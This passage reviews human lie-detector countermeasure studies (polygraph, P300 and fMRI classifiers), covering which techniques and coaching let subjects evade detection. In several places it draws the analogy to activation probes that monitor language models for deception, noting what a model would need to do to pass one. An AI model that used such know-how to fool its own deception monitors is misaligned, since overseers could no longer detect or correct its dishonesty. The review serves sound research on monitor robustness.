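Counting backward by sevens let about half of Honts's trained volunteers pass a comparison question test. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that it was largely ineffective against the P300 test, both in their own pilot study and in a 2002 study by Sasaki, Hira and Matsuda.

They don't explain the failure, but the way the test works suggests a reason. On the polygraph, the subject can start counting at the comparison question and only needs a bodily reaction then. In a P300 test, counting is a general distraction unconnected to any particular word. The thief still has no reason to treat "watch" differently from "bracelet", so "ring" is still the only rare word that means something.

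Distraction could still help a little if it weakened every P300. The suspect described earlier had a mean difference of 4 microvolts, with a standard deviation of 2. Halving that difference without reducing the noise would leave it only one standard deviation above zero, too little for a guilty result. Counting evidently didn't weaken the waves that much.

### A more realistic crime

In *The Role of Psychophysiology in Forensic Assessments*, Mertens (2006) tested the same countermeasure at a different laboratory with a more elaborate mock crime. The 63 guilty students entered an off-limits room, broke into a computer and stole objects from a virtual apartment. Staff then pretended to apprehend them outside the room and interrogated them. The study offered a $100 bonus for success. Another 16 students explored a version of the apartment that did not contain the incriminating objects.

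One group learned secret acts for the irrelevant items, much as in Rosenfeld's experiments. Two other groups reacted to the targets instead, by imagining a bully slapping them or by pressing their toes. The idea was that some analyses use the target as the standard for a recognised item, so that an exaggerated response to it would make the response to the critical item look less like recognition. Mertens analysed the recordings in three ways: by the size of the P300, by correlation, and by a Bayesian method that combines several features of the wave into a probability of recognition. The table gives the share of each group that each method flagged as guilty:

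| Group | People | Size | Bayesian | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 16 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Guilty, no countermeasure | 15 | 47% | 47% | 27% |
| Guilty, imagined slap at targets | 18 | 11% | 17% | 11% |
| Guilty, toe press at targets | 15 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Guilty, secret acts at irrelevant items | 15 | 27% | 13% | 7% |

The test missed more than half of the guilty students who did nothing to evade it, which left the countermeasures fewer detections to prevent. Mertens suggests that these students may have remembered the details less well than people do in a simple staged theft, or that they had learned the targets so thoroughly that the critical items stood out less. Hit rates did not differ significantly among the four guilty groups. When Mertens pooled the three countermeasure groups, their hit rate was significantly lower than the untrained group's for the size and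 Bayesian methods, but not for correlation.

The secret acts were hard to carry out. Only 53 percent of the students in that group roughly followed the instructions, and the rest improvised. Reacting to the targets was simpler and worked at least as well against the size method, which is odd because that method ignores the targets. This may be because the extra task at the targets left less attention for the other words.

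The correlation method's hit rate was lowest, at 7 percent, for the students who used secret acts at the irrelevant items, yet its AUROC for that group was 0.96, higher than the 0.88 for untrained thieves. These students' scores were very well separated from those of innocent students, but nearly all fell in the range that the method treats as indeterminate. With a different threshold, the method could have caught far more of these students. For the size method, the AUROC fell from 0.75 to between 0.51 and 0.58, so moving the threshold would have helped little.

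In the published version, *The role of psychophysiology in forensic assessments*, Mertens and Allen (2008) conclude that a guilty verdict is likely to be correct but that an innocent or indeterminate one can't be usefully interpreted. A rough calculation from the dissertation's figures supports this. The size method cleared all 16 innocent students and 39 of the 48 (81 percent) who used a countermeasure. If the police think there is a 50 percent chance that a suspect knows about the crime, and that a guilty suspect would use a countermeasure, passing the test lowers that chance only to 45 percent.

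### Suppressing the memory itself

In all these experiments, subjects added something to the test, such as a movement or a mental image. A subject might instead read the word "ring" and stop the memory of the theft from coming to mind, which would lower the incriminating response directly.

*Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests* (Bergström, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) tested the assumption that a reminder of a crime triggers recognition whether the suspect wants it to or not. The 48 volunteers, 24 in each of two experiments, imagined burgling a series of rooms on a computer and found an object in each. They then took a P300 test in three parts. In one part, the critical items were objects from the burglary and the volunteers tried to recall as much as possible. In another, they tried to keep all memories of the burglary out of mind,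 without distracting themselves and while paying full attention to every word. In the third, they were innocent, because none of the words came from their burglary.

In the first experiment, critical items, irrelevant items and targets were equally common. Suppression removed the difference between critical and irrelevant items. But this version of the test worked poorly even when the volunteers cooperated, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66 depending on how the researchers measured the P300. The second experiment used the normal proportions, with critical items making up one sixth of the words. Suppression reduced the difference by about half, and the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.69 on one measure and from 0.87 to 0.70 on another.

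The volunteers' responses to the targets and irrelevant items stayed the same, so they were not simply paying less attention. They also still remembered the burglary afterwards, recalling the suppressed objects at least as well as objects that had not appeared in the test, though less well than the ones they had tried to remember. A missing P300 therefore shows, at most, that a person isn't recalling the crime at that moment.

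Averaged over both experiments and all measures, the proportion of people the test flagged was 22 percentage points higher when they cooperated than when they suppressed. This probably overstates the effect of suppression, because cooperating meant trying to recall the crime in as much detail as possible, which an ordinary guilty suspect doesn't do. The study had no condition in which guilty people received neutral instructions.

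*Suppressing Unwanted Autobiographical Memories Reduces Their Automatic Influences* (Hu, Bergström and colleagues, 2015) included such a group. Fifty-two people each stole a ring from a professor's mailbox, and 26 others only wrote their initials on a board nearby. Half of the guilty participants received no special instructions, while the researchers told the other half to keep the theft out of mind throughout the test without thinking of something else instead. The test was the Complex Trial Protocol, a P300 test that Rosenfeld's laboratory designed to resist countermeasures.

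The researchers measured the P300 and also the dip in voltage that follows it. The table shows how much larger the response to "ring" was than the response to other items, in microvolts:

| Group | P300 alone | From P300 peak to the following dip |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, no instructions | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| Guilty, suppressing | 0.38 | 1.97 |
| Innocent | −0.09 | 0.24 |

Suppression worked against the P300 measure alone. The remaining difference of 0.38 was not statistically significant, and the suppressors' results did not differ significantly from those of innocent people. But the dip after the P300 was deeper for "ring" than for the other words, especially among the suppressors. Hu and colleagues suggest that this deeper dip may reflect the conflict between recognising the ring and trying not to. When they measured from the peak of the P300 to the bottom of the dip, most of the difference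 between "ring" and the other words returned. According to a later review, *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, this combined measure could accurately identify individual suppressors.

Rosenfeld's laboratory already preferred the peak-to-dip measure of the P300 before anybody had tried suppression against it. Bergström and colleagues also used a peak-to-dip measure, and in their second experiment suppression affected it least, with the AUROC falling only from 0.83 to 0.76. They searched the rest of the recordings for another trace of suppression and found none. Both studies found that people can reduce the P300 to a remembered crime, but their results differ on whether doing so leaves a separate trace.

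Bergström took part in both studies, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. Suppression also takes effort. *Successfully controlling intrusive memories is harder when control must be sustained* (van Schie and Anderson, 2017) found that, in a memory task unrelated to lie detection, people had more trouble keeping memories out when they had to do so without a break. The test in Hu's experiment took about half an hour and showed the word "ring" 50 times.

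## Brain scans: a trained classifier meets a new strategy

The human lie detection test most like an activation probe is a linear classifier trained on brain scans. Its training examples come from volunteers who follow instructions, but police would want to use the classifier on suspects who try to defeat it. Three experiments measured how much less accurate the classifier becomes when volunteers try to defeat it.

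### Twelve birth dates

In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) asked 12 students to hide their date of birth. The students saw dates one at a time, including their own birth date and four irrelevant dates, and denied that their own meant anything to them. A linear classifier detected the concealment in all 12 students from activity in three frontal brain regions.

The students then used a countermeasure copied from Rosenfeld's P300 experiments. They made an imperceptible movement of a finger or toe at three of the four irrelevant dates, and the classifier detected only 4 of the 12 students. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 74 to 100 percent without the countermeasure and 10 to 65 percent with it. But the same students took both tests, and eight were detected the first time but not the second. If the countermeasure made no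 difference, the probability of all eight changes going in the same direction would be 1 in 128.

Ganis and colleagues explain the result by salience, or how much an item stands out. The frontal regions respond to anything salient, whether the student's birth date or a date that requires a secret movement. Suppose the response is 10 for the birth date and 2 for each irrelevant date, a difference of 8. If the movements raise the response to three of the irrelevant dates to 8, the average for all four irrelevant dates is 6.5 and the difference falls to 3.5. The students made no movement for the fourth date because the birth date would otherwise have been the only one without a movement, which might have made it stand out again.

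The conditions favoured the students, who knew the irrelevant dates in advance and had 36 practice trials. They took the tests in a fixed order, with the countermeasure last, so tiredness or familiarity with the dates could have contributed to the drop. No innocent group used the countermeasure, though an innocent person who attached a movement to the wrong date might look guilty.

### Hiding a number by thought alone

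The brain has to plan even an invisible movement. In *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019), Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, including Ganis, point out that an analyst could detect the 2011 countermeasure from activity in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement. They therefore tested a countermeasure that involved only thought.

Twenty people in Padua saw the digits 3 to 8 one at a time in a brain scanner, under three conditions. In the first, none of the digits was secret. In the second, each person had a secret number and denied knowing it, believing that the experimenter was in another room trying to identify it from the brain images. In the third, they also used a mental strategy. When the secret number appeared, they concentrated on superficial features such as its font, size and colour. When one of the four irrelevant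 numbers appeared, they recalled memories they associated with it. They had only 12 practice trials.

The strategy therefore aimed to weaken the response to the critical item and to strengthen the responses to the irrelevant ones. Hsu and colleagues thought that a strategy for the secret number alone would backfire, because the only number with a special task would stand out. They measured the responses in seven brain regions identified in the 2011 study. The averages, in arbitrary units, were:

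| | Secret number | Irrelevant numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the number, no strategy | 3.22 | 0.71 | 2.51 |
| Hiding the number with the strategy | 2.06 | 0.89 | 1.17 |

The weaker response to the secret number accounts for about 87 percent of the reduction in the difference between the secret and irrelevant numbers. The small rise for the irrelevant numbers was not statistically significant. People can apparently lower an incriminating brain response, which is what a language model would have to do to pass an activation probe. But the experiment doesn't prove that concentrating on the font caused the reduction. In Rosenfeld's three-week experiment, the P300 to the birth date also shrank, although those students did nothing when it appeared, so giving the other numbers a meaning may have been enough here too.

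Hsu and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the difference between each person's brain activity for the secret number and for the irrelevant numbers. Some classifiers used only the seven regions. Others used the whole brain, divided into 26,452 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. The researchers also varied the training examples. Some classifiers learned to distinguish people with no secret from people who hid one without a strategy, and others learned from people who were using the strategy. The researchers always tested them on people whose scans they had left out of the training. The table shows the AUROC for telling people with a secret from people without one:

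| Input to the classifier | No strategy | Strategy, classifier trained without it | Strategy, classifier trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of 7 regions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1,069 voxels in those regions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 26,452 voxels, whole brain | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

An examiner who doesn't know what strategy to expect would have to use a classifier trained without it. Those classifiers had a statistically significant drop in AUROC with both kinds of regional data but not with whole-brain data. Hsu and colleagues suggest that whole-brain analysis may therefore resist mental countermeasures better.

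That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With 20 people in each condition, an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so the study could easily have missed a real drop. The hit rates also suggest a substantial loss. With the false alarm rate held at 20 percent, the strategy reduced the whole-brain classifier's hit rate from 65 to 42 percent. The hit rate fell from 80 to 61 percent for the classifier using the seven averages, and from 75 to 37 percent for the one using the voxels in those regions. The whole-brain classifier therefore lost less than the voxel classifier and slightly more than the one using averages.

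Training on people who used the strategy raised the AUROC only for the whole-brain classifier. To find out why, the researchers gradually added as many as 200 randomly placed regions to the original seven. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.79 for people using the strategy and fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for those without one. Most of the useful information about strategy users evidently lay outside the regions that worked best for ordinary concealment.

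That information could have been a remaining trace of the secret number, or it could have been the strategy itself, since these people were inspecting a font at one number and recalling memories at the others. Hsu and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two because it had no group that used such a strategy without having a secret.

Participants again completed the conditions in a fixed order, with the strategy condition last. The researchers found no sign that the response to the secret number faded with repetition between the first and second halves of either condition.

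### Disguising a memory

The strategy in Padua was based on an earlier experiment by Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*. Their test is closer to an activation probe, because its classifier labeled the brain activity for each item separately rather than the difference between a critical item and irrelevant ones.

The 24 participants, all men, memorised photographs of 200 faces by inventing stories about the people in them. The next day, in the scanner, they saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones. For the first half of the session, they reported truthfully whether each face was old or new. The researchers then told them to try to stop a computer from detecting which faces they recognised.

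They gave the men a different strategy for each kind of face. If a man recognised a face, he was to press the button for "new", keep the memory from coming to mind, and study the lighting, exposure or lines in the photograph. If the face was new to him, he was to press "old", think of somebody he knew who looked similar, and relive memories of that person. He had ten seconds for each face.

The classifier used logistic regression, the same method as the standard activation probe, with a weight for each of 23,013 voxels. The researchers excluded the brain areas that control movement, so that the classifier couldn't simply learn which button the men had pressed. They trained one classifier on the truthful half of the session and another on the half with the disguise, using only faces that the men had correctly identified as old or new. The AUROC for distinguishing old faces from new ones was:

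| Classifier trained on | Tested on truthful half | Tested on disguised half |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful half | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Disguised half | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The classifier trained on truthful answers did no better than guessing once the men used the disguise. The most confident tenth of its judgements were 52 percent correct, compared with 73 percent when the men were truthful. Even for the 12 men on whom the classifier had worked best, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.48.

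A classifier can fail on new data because the task has changed, even if nobody is using a countermeasure. The timing of the brain activity is better evidence that the disguise was working. Between four and six seconds after a face appeared, the classifier could still tell old faces from new ones slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. (The blood response measured by a scanner lags several seconds behind the neurons.) A classifier that merely failed to transfer should score about 0.5. But when the researchers trained a classifier on truthful activity from that early period and applied it to disguised activity four seconds later, the AUROC was 0.43, significantly below chance, which means it tended to mistake old faces for new ones and vice versa.

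This pattern fits the instructions, because each man had to recognise a face before he could choose the right strategy and disguise his reaction. The early signal was stronger in men who remembered the faces better (correlation 0.46), so a vivid memory may be harder to hide. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, note that the memories in this experiment were weak, because the men had seen each face only twice, for two seconds each.

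The second classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 on disguised faces, which was better than the first did on truthful ones. The disguise had replaced one difference between old and new faces with another, because every old face now led to one mental task and every new face to a different one. The voxels that contributed most to the classifier's output were in areas active during those two tasks. But the researchers could train this classifier only because they knew which strategy the men were using and which faces each man had seen before. An examiner with a real suspect would know neither. The second classifier was also useless on people who answered truthfully.

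The result also doesn't show that hiding recognition is enough by itself. The AUROC compares old faces with new ones, and the men disguised their responses to both. Part of the drop may have come from new faces that the classifier scored as familiar.

### The effect of not being asked

This kind of classifier can fail even when people have no reason to hide anything. In the second experiment of *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010), participants saw old and new faces but only had to say whether each was male or female. According to Rissman and Murphy, the classifier then did no better than chance, although similar classifiers worked well when people had to say whether they remembered a face. The classifier seems to work only when people think about whether they recognise a face, so a suspect might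 be able to defeat it by thinking about something else.

Uncapher and colleagues chose their strategies partly because of this problem. Their participants had to pay attention to their memory of every face before they could disguise it, and the classifier still failed.

Beliefs about the test may also change what the scanner records, though not always to the subject's advantage. *Deception research today*, an overview of a collection of studies, describes an experiment by Sip and colleagues in which brain activity differed more between lies and truthful answers when participants believed a lie detector was switched on. Telling people about the test could therefore make their lies easier to detect if they have no effective strategy.

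### Whether richer signals help

Classifiers that use the whole brain haven't been consistently better than those that use a few selected regions, even with cooperative subjects. Hsu and colleagues cite one study in which a classifier with 65,166 voxels was right less than 60 percent of the time, and did better after the researchers selected the most useful voxels. In another study, by Peth and colleagues in 2015, a whole-brain classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 in one comparison but only 0.71 in another, which was not significantly better than chance. A whole-brain scan contains far more information, which might make it harder to disguise, but with thousands of voxels and only a few dozen people, a classifier can easily learn accidental features of its training data.

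Classifiers may be more accurate when memories are richer. Rissman and Murphy describe a 2016 experiment in which people wore a camera around the neck for three weeks. About a week later, they lay in a scanner and looked at short sequences of photographs, some from their own camera and some from other people's. A classifier distinguished the events they recognised as their own from those they correctly judged to be someone else's with 91 percent accuracy, and with at least 80 percent for every participant. A classifier trained on the earlier experiment with faces was also right more than two-thirds of the time on these photographs, so the signal isn't specific to one kind of picture. But nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. If strong memories are harder to disguise, as the results of Uncapher and colleagues suggest, the strategies should work less well on memories like these.

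The classifier detected whether people felt that they recognised a face, which usually but not always matches whether they had seen it, and better data may not solve this problem. In the first experiment with faces, the classifier was right 83 percent of the time when it compared old faces that people recognised with new faces that they correctly called new. It was right only 59 percent of the time at telling correctly recognised faces from new faces that people falsely remembered. When people failed to recognise a face they had studied, it couldn't tell that face from a new one at all.

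Peth and colleagues found a similar problem using a staged theft of money and a compact disc. One group planned and carried out the theft, a second only planned it, and a third learned some of the details in an innocent context. The classifier reliably detected whether a person knew details of the crime, but it could not distinguish the three groups significantly better than chance.

Another problem with experiments on lying is that participants usually lie on instruction. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing for lawyers, asks whether a person who gives a false answer because an experimenter told them to is lying at all. If not, a classifier trained on such answers may have learned to detect obedience to an unusual instruction, or the effort of remembering when to apply it. Researchers who train activation probes by telling a model to "pretend" to be deceptive face much the same objection.

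## How much a subject has to know about the test

In nearly every experiment in which people beat a lie detector, a researcher who understood the test had told them how. Most suspects get no such coaching, so they improvise countermeasures or read about the test beforehand, and neither has worked nearly as well.

Four kinds of help in beating a test are easy to confuse. Theory means knowing how the test works, for instance that a polygraph examiner compares reactions to two types of question. Telling the questions apart means recognizing, in the few seconds available, that "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" is a comparison question. A technique is something the subject can do to move the recorded signal in the direction the subject wants. Feedback is information about whether the technique worked, such as a look at the chart. A suspect who has read a book about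 polygraphs may know the theory and still fail to recognize the comparison question.

### Subjects who improvise

People who know nothing about the test still try to beat it. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, looked at 65 people from four mock-crime experiments. About 60 percent of the guilty participants said they had tried to beat the test (two later accounts give 65 percent), mostly by relaxing or controlling their breathing, and none of them passed.

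The larger experiment by Honts and colleagues in 2001 found even more improvising. At least one countermeasure was tried by 86 of the 96 guilty volunteers (89.6 percent) and 44 of the 96 innocent ones (45.8 percent), which gives the 67.7 percent overall reported in the paper's summary. The guilty volunteers reported 97 mental countermeasures, 37 changes in breathing and only 10 physical acts. Some told themselves that they hadn't really stolen the dollar, because the study had instructed them to take it. Others imagined being outside the room. A guilty person needs to react more strongly to the comparison questions, and neither trick gives them a reason to.

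These efforts did not measurably help the guilty. Those who tried something had slightly more incriminating scores than those who didn't, but the correlation of −0.15 was not statistically significant. Although only ten guilty people had tried nothing, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation, about −0.34 to 0.05, makes a substantial benefit unlikely. The reward for passing was only one dollar, though, and people with more to lose might try harder.

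Innocent volunteers who tried to look more truthful had an average score of −3.91, which is less truthful than the +4.55 average of innocent volunteers who tried nothing. Both averages would be inconclusive by Rovner's cut-offs of plus and minus 6. The volunteers decided for themselves whether to try anything, so the countermeasure may not have caused the lower score. An innocent person frightened by the accusation would probably react to it strongly and also be more likely to try to calm down. Relaxing at every question should pull a score towards zero, not below it, so the negative average suggests either that these people were more anxious to begin with or that they made their effort at the relevant questions, where the effort itself could have produced a reaction.

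Other experiments don't show the same harm. In *Spontaneous Countermeasures During Polygraph Examinations*, Otter-Henderson and Honts (2001) tested 80 people about the details on a job application. Half of the people had falsified two details. Of these 40 deceptive applicants, 31 tried countermeasures, as did 12 of the 40 truthful ones. The countermeasures made no significant difference to either group.

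That experiment used the relevant-irrelevant test, which has no comparison questions of the usual kind. A computer combined the bodily reactions to each question into one weighted score, and the test compared the largest of these scores with a fixed criterion. An activation probe works more like this than like the comparison question test. A deceptive applicant could in principle have passed by reacting less, without telling any questions apart. Untrained people apparently couldn't do even that, but the evidence is weak because only nine deceptive applicants made no attempt to beat the test and the test was not very accurate. Human examiners classified 65 percent of the applicants correctly, and an automated version classified 77.5 percent correctly.

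### Subjects who read about the test

Rovner's experiment is the best test of how much reading helps a subject, because it compared informed and uninformed subjects directly. He divided 36 thieves and 36 innocent men into three equal groups. The uninformed men waited for 40 minutes with newspapers and magazines. The informed men spent the same time with a booklet, a recording of its text and an experimenter who answered questions. A third group had the booklet and then took two practice tests.

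Rovner (1979), in *The Effects of Information and Practice on the Accuracy of Physiological Detection*, reprints the booklet, which was thorough. It explained the theory, listed the positions of the relevant and comparison questions, and showed sample charts of truthful and deceptive reactions. It also told readers more than once that they would look truthful only if they reacted more strongly to the comparison questions. The table gives the results, with average scores from the first three charts:

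| Group | Guilty men who passed | Innocent men who failed | Average score, guilty | Average score, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −12.6 | +18.1 |
| Informed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | −10.9 | +15.2 |
| Informed and practised | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | −5.7 | +5.6 |

Excluding inconclusive tests, the examiners were 95 percent accurate for the uninformed men, 95 percent for the men who had only the information booklet, and 71 percent for those who had also practised.

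The informed men may not have absorbed enough of the theory to apply it, which requires telling relevant questions from comparison questions. After the test, only 16 of the 24 could list which were which, although they had studied the difference less than two hours earlier. Two of the 24 uninformed men could also do so. More than 16 of the informed men may have known during the test, because recalling the questions afterwards is harder than recognizing them as they come.

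The booklet was also a poor guide to technique. Some of its methods can produce a reaction on demand, but it also described counting the bricks in a wall while answering automatically, breathing very regularly, and telling oneself that the question doesn't apply. For example, a thief who had taken ten dollars might tell himself that he had taken two five-dollar bills. By the booklet's own account of the scoring, these last three methods should not produce a pass, because they don't make the reaction to a comparison question larger. Yet the men most often chose controlled breathing, relaxation and this kind of rationalisation.

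Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, studied 20 guilty and 20 innocent participants. Half of each group took home a book that explained the test and possible countermeasures, then returned a week later for the polygraph. The examiner used a version of the test in which the examiner and the participant both know that the answers to the comparison questions are lies. Having the book made no significant difference to the test's accuracy, and participants who reported using countermeasures looked less truthful than the others.

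The link between using countermeasures and looking deceptive is hard to interpret. In the other experiments, guilty people were much more likely than innocent people to try countermeasures. If that was also true here, countermeasures would correlate with deceptive-looking results even if they had no effect, unless the analysis compared guilty people only with each other.

### Whether information alone is harmless

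Honts and Alloway tested only ten informed guilty participants, too few to support their conclusion that worries about guilty people passing with the help of readily available information "seem unfounded". Even if none of the ten had passed, the true pass rate for such people could still be about a quarter. If it were 26 percent, the chance of seeing no passes among ten would be 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5 percent.

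A comparison between two groups of ten is even weaker. If none of the uninformed guilty people passed, at least five of the ten informed ones would have had to pass for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .03). With expert coaching, about half passed. If the book had worked exactly as well, an experiment of this size would have missed the effect nearly four times in ten, judging by pass rates. Comparing numerical scores would be more sensitive, but the small groups would still limit it.

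None of Rovner's 12 informed thieves passed, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 22 percent on the pass rate. If nobody passed in the later experiment either, combining the two would lower the limit to about 13 percent. That would be good evidence that reading is less effective than coaching, but not that it is harmless. A pass rate of one in ten would still be possible, and it would matter to an agency that tests thousands of people.

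According to Honts and colleagues, David Lykken claimed he gave information to a prisoner in Ohio, who used it to help several other inmates beat the prison's polygraph tests. Nobody ran a comparison group, so we can't tell from this story how often such advice works. But prisoners who can share advice and question someone who has already taken the test may learn more than a volunteer studying a book alone.

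### What two practice tests changed

The third group in Rovner's experiment read the same booklet and then took two practice polygraph tests about the theft, with questions almost identical to those on the real test. After each practice test, the men could study their own charts and ask the experimenter how well they had done. Three of the 12 guilty men then passed the real test.

This is weak evidence that practice helps the guilty. Three passes out of 12, compared with none out of 12 in the informed group, could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .22). The true pass rate could be from about 5 to 57 percent, a range that includes the rate for coached subjects. The guilty men's average score moved 6.9 points towards zero (95 percent confidence interval about −2 to 16), which wasn't statistically significant either.

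The innocent men's average fell further, by a significant 12.5 points, and three of them failed the test instead of one. Countermeasures can't explain this, since only one of the 12 said he had used any. More likely, comparison questions work on innocent people partly by making them uncomfortable, and a question about old thefts is less uncomfortable the third time. Reading the booklet hadn't had this effect, as the informed innocent men still averaged +15.2.

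If practice had simply made every question less upsetting, the scores of guilty men should have shrunk in the same way. The scores for each channel suggest that something else may have happened to them:

| Group | Skin conductance | Blood flow in the finger | Blood pressure | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, uninformed | −6.6 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Guilty, practised | −5.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
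| Innocent, uninformed | +6.0 | +2.0 | +6.3 | +3.8 |
| Innocent, practised | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +1.5 |

The practised innocent men lost nearly all of their skin conductance score. The practised guilty men kept most of their incriminating skin conductance score but lost almost everything in the other three channels. Honts's coached subjects showed a similar pattern: their skin response was hard to change, and they had more success in the cardiovascular channels. The guilty men may therefore have been doing something deliberate that partly worked, but with 12 men in each group, this is only weak evidence.

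In Rovner's experiment, 11 of the 12 guilty men who had practised used countermeasures. Of the three who passed, one controlled his breathing and rationalised, one controlled his breathing and relaxed, and one relaxed, rationalised and deliberately lied in answer to the comparison questions. Many of the men who failed had used the same methods. Rovner doubts that the techniques alone produced the passes, and attributes the fall in accuracy to the combination of detailed information and feedback. But every group that practised had also read the booklet and seen the charts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of familiarity with the questions.

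The men were poor at predicting whether they had passed. Seven guilty men who had read the booklet, four of whom had also practised, expected to pass before they heard the verdict, but only one of them did. Two of the three men who passed had not expected to. A person who cannot see the chart apparently has little sense of whether a countermeasure is working.

Rovner expected the effect to be smaller in real cases. The men in his study took the test immediately after practising, and a suspect could rarely rehearse the examiner's actual questions. To practise, a guilty suspect would also need a polygraph and someone competent to run it, and an examiner who helped would violate the profession's code of ethics.

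### When practice was not enough

People often cite Lykken's 1960 experiment as evidence that informed people can't beat the concealed information test. But besides getting the 15-minute lecture that Rovner describes, his 20 subjects practised producing skin responses while watching their own readings. They could also easily tell the critical items from the others, because the critical items were facts about their own lives, such as their mother's first name.

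Each of the test's 25 questions offered the subject's own answer and those of four other people, and Lykken ranked the five reactions by size. If the reactions didn't depend on which answer was the subject's own, that answer should take each rank about five times. Lykken gave a point for each time beyond five that it took the same rank. A subject who always reacted most to his own answer would score 20, but so would one who always reacted more to the other four, because his own answer would always rank last.

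Reacting to the irrelevant items, which works against most concealed information tests, was therefore not enough. A subject had to spread his reactions so evenly that his reaction to his own answer had no usual rank among the others. Lykken told his subjects this and advised them to react to the other answers as randomly as possible. They knew the theory, had a technique and some feedback, and could tell the items apart, but none of them succeeded. One reason may be that people are bad at acting randomly, especially over 25 questions and with a bodily reaction they can barely control.

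### What a coach adds

Honts and colleagues say that Rovner's subjects received information similar to that given to coached subjects, but without the expert training. In practice, the instructions differed mainly in precision. Rovner's booklet listed many methods and let the reader choose. In his thesis experiment, Honts assigned each coached student one technique and explained when to use it. A student can follow an instruction to bite the tongue at every comparison question without understanding why it works.

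Clear instructions were not sufficient, since only one of those 24 students passed, compared with about half of the coached subjects in later experiments.

The gap between this half and the zero passes among Rovner's 12 informed thieves is large enough that coaching probably helps more than reading. But the two figures come from different experiments, with different examiners, staged crimes, rewards and groups of volunteers. None of these experiments gave some guilty subjects a book and others a coach and then tested both the same way. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the choice of technique, the timing or the rehearsal.

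### What the brain experiments supplied

In a concealed information test, a guilty person can already tell the relevant items from the irrelevant ones. Rosenfeld's subjects were also taught the secret acts, which they could use without knowing what a P300 was. The volunteers in the scanner received exact instructions for each kind of item, and Ganis's students even knew the irrelevant dates in advance. Following these instructions made the detector much less accurate in most cases, even though none of the subjects watched their own brain activity and adjusted to it.

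Countermeasure instructions can still be difficult to follow, as they were for about half of the students told to perform secret acts in Mertens's experiment. Suppressing a memory takes less knowledge, since the subject doesn't need to know the irrelevant items. But Hu's guilty participants who received no instructions produced a clear P300 to "ring", so people don't seem to suppress such a memory effectively unless somebody suggests it.

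### Which kinds of help are necessary

Subjects most clearly need a technique that fits the test. Trying hard and knowing that countermeasures exist don't make up for choosing the wrong one. Nearly all the guilty volunteers in the 2001 study tried a countermeasure, but their efforts failed because relaxing and rationalising don't change what the examiner scores. A technique that works on one test may also fail on another, as counting backward did against the P300.

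A subject doesn't have to understand the test if someone else understands it well enough to choose the technique for them, as the researchers did for the volunteers in the brain experiments. This may be why information alone has helped subjects so little, since a reader of Rovner's booklet had to turn a general theory into a plan in 40 minutes and then carry it out without help.

To beat a test that compares one reaction with another, a subject has to be able to tell the items apart, because a reaction added to every item cancels out. This follows from the scoring rules, but no researcher has tested it by teaching people an effective technique and then keeping them from knowing when to use it. The subject doesn't need to tell the items apart if the test compares a single score with a fixed threshold, as an activation probe does.

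Feedback during training is not necessary, because subjects in the P300 and fMRI experiments succeeded without seeing their own signals. The human experiments provide little evidence on whether feedback could replace a teacher. Rovner's men had already read the booklet when they took their two practice tests. Corcoran and colleagues trained people with biofeedback in 1978, but Rovner points out that they didn't assign people to groups at random, offered no reward for passing and only asked them to lie about a playing card. No one gave subjects who knew nothing about the test hundreds of scored attempts to see whether they would find a working technique by trial and error.

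## Detecting the countermeasure and redesigning the test

Examiners can design a test that still works when somebody uses a countermeasure, or they can look for signs that somebody is using one. For example, a well-designed test may still flag a thief who secretly wiggles a toe to beat it, even if it doesn't detect the movement. A sensor under the chair may detect the movement, but that doesn't show whether the person stole anything.

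Innocent people also use countermeasures, so detecting one does not prove guilt. In the 2001 experiment by Honts and colleagues, 86 guilty and 44 innocent volunteers tried to influence the test. An examiner who detected every attempt and judged all these volunteers guilty would have been wrong about a third of them, even though half of all the volunteers in the experiment were guilty. In the National Research Council's hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, the same rates would mean that about 9 spies and 4,600 loyal employees tried to influence the test.

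### What polygraph examiners notice

Polygraph examiners used to be confident that they could see physical countermeasures. Honts and Hodes cite two who wrote in 1977 that an experienced examiner should discover any attempt to distort a test. But in the two experiments Honts and Hodes report, experienced examiners did no better than chance at telling which students were biting their tongues or pressing their toes. Adding a blood pressure cuff in the second experiment didn't bring them above chance. With only 43 trained students, the experiments could have missed a modest ability to spot countermeasures, but not the near-certain detection that examiners claimed.

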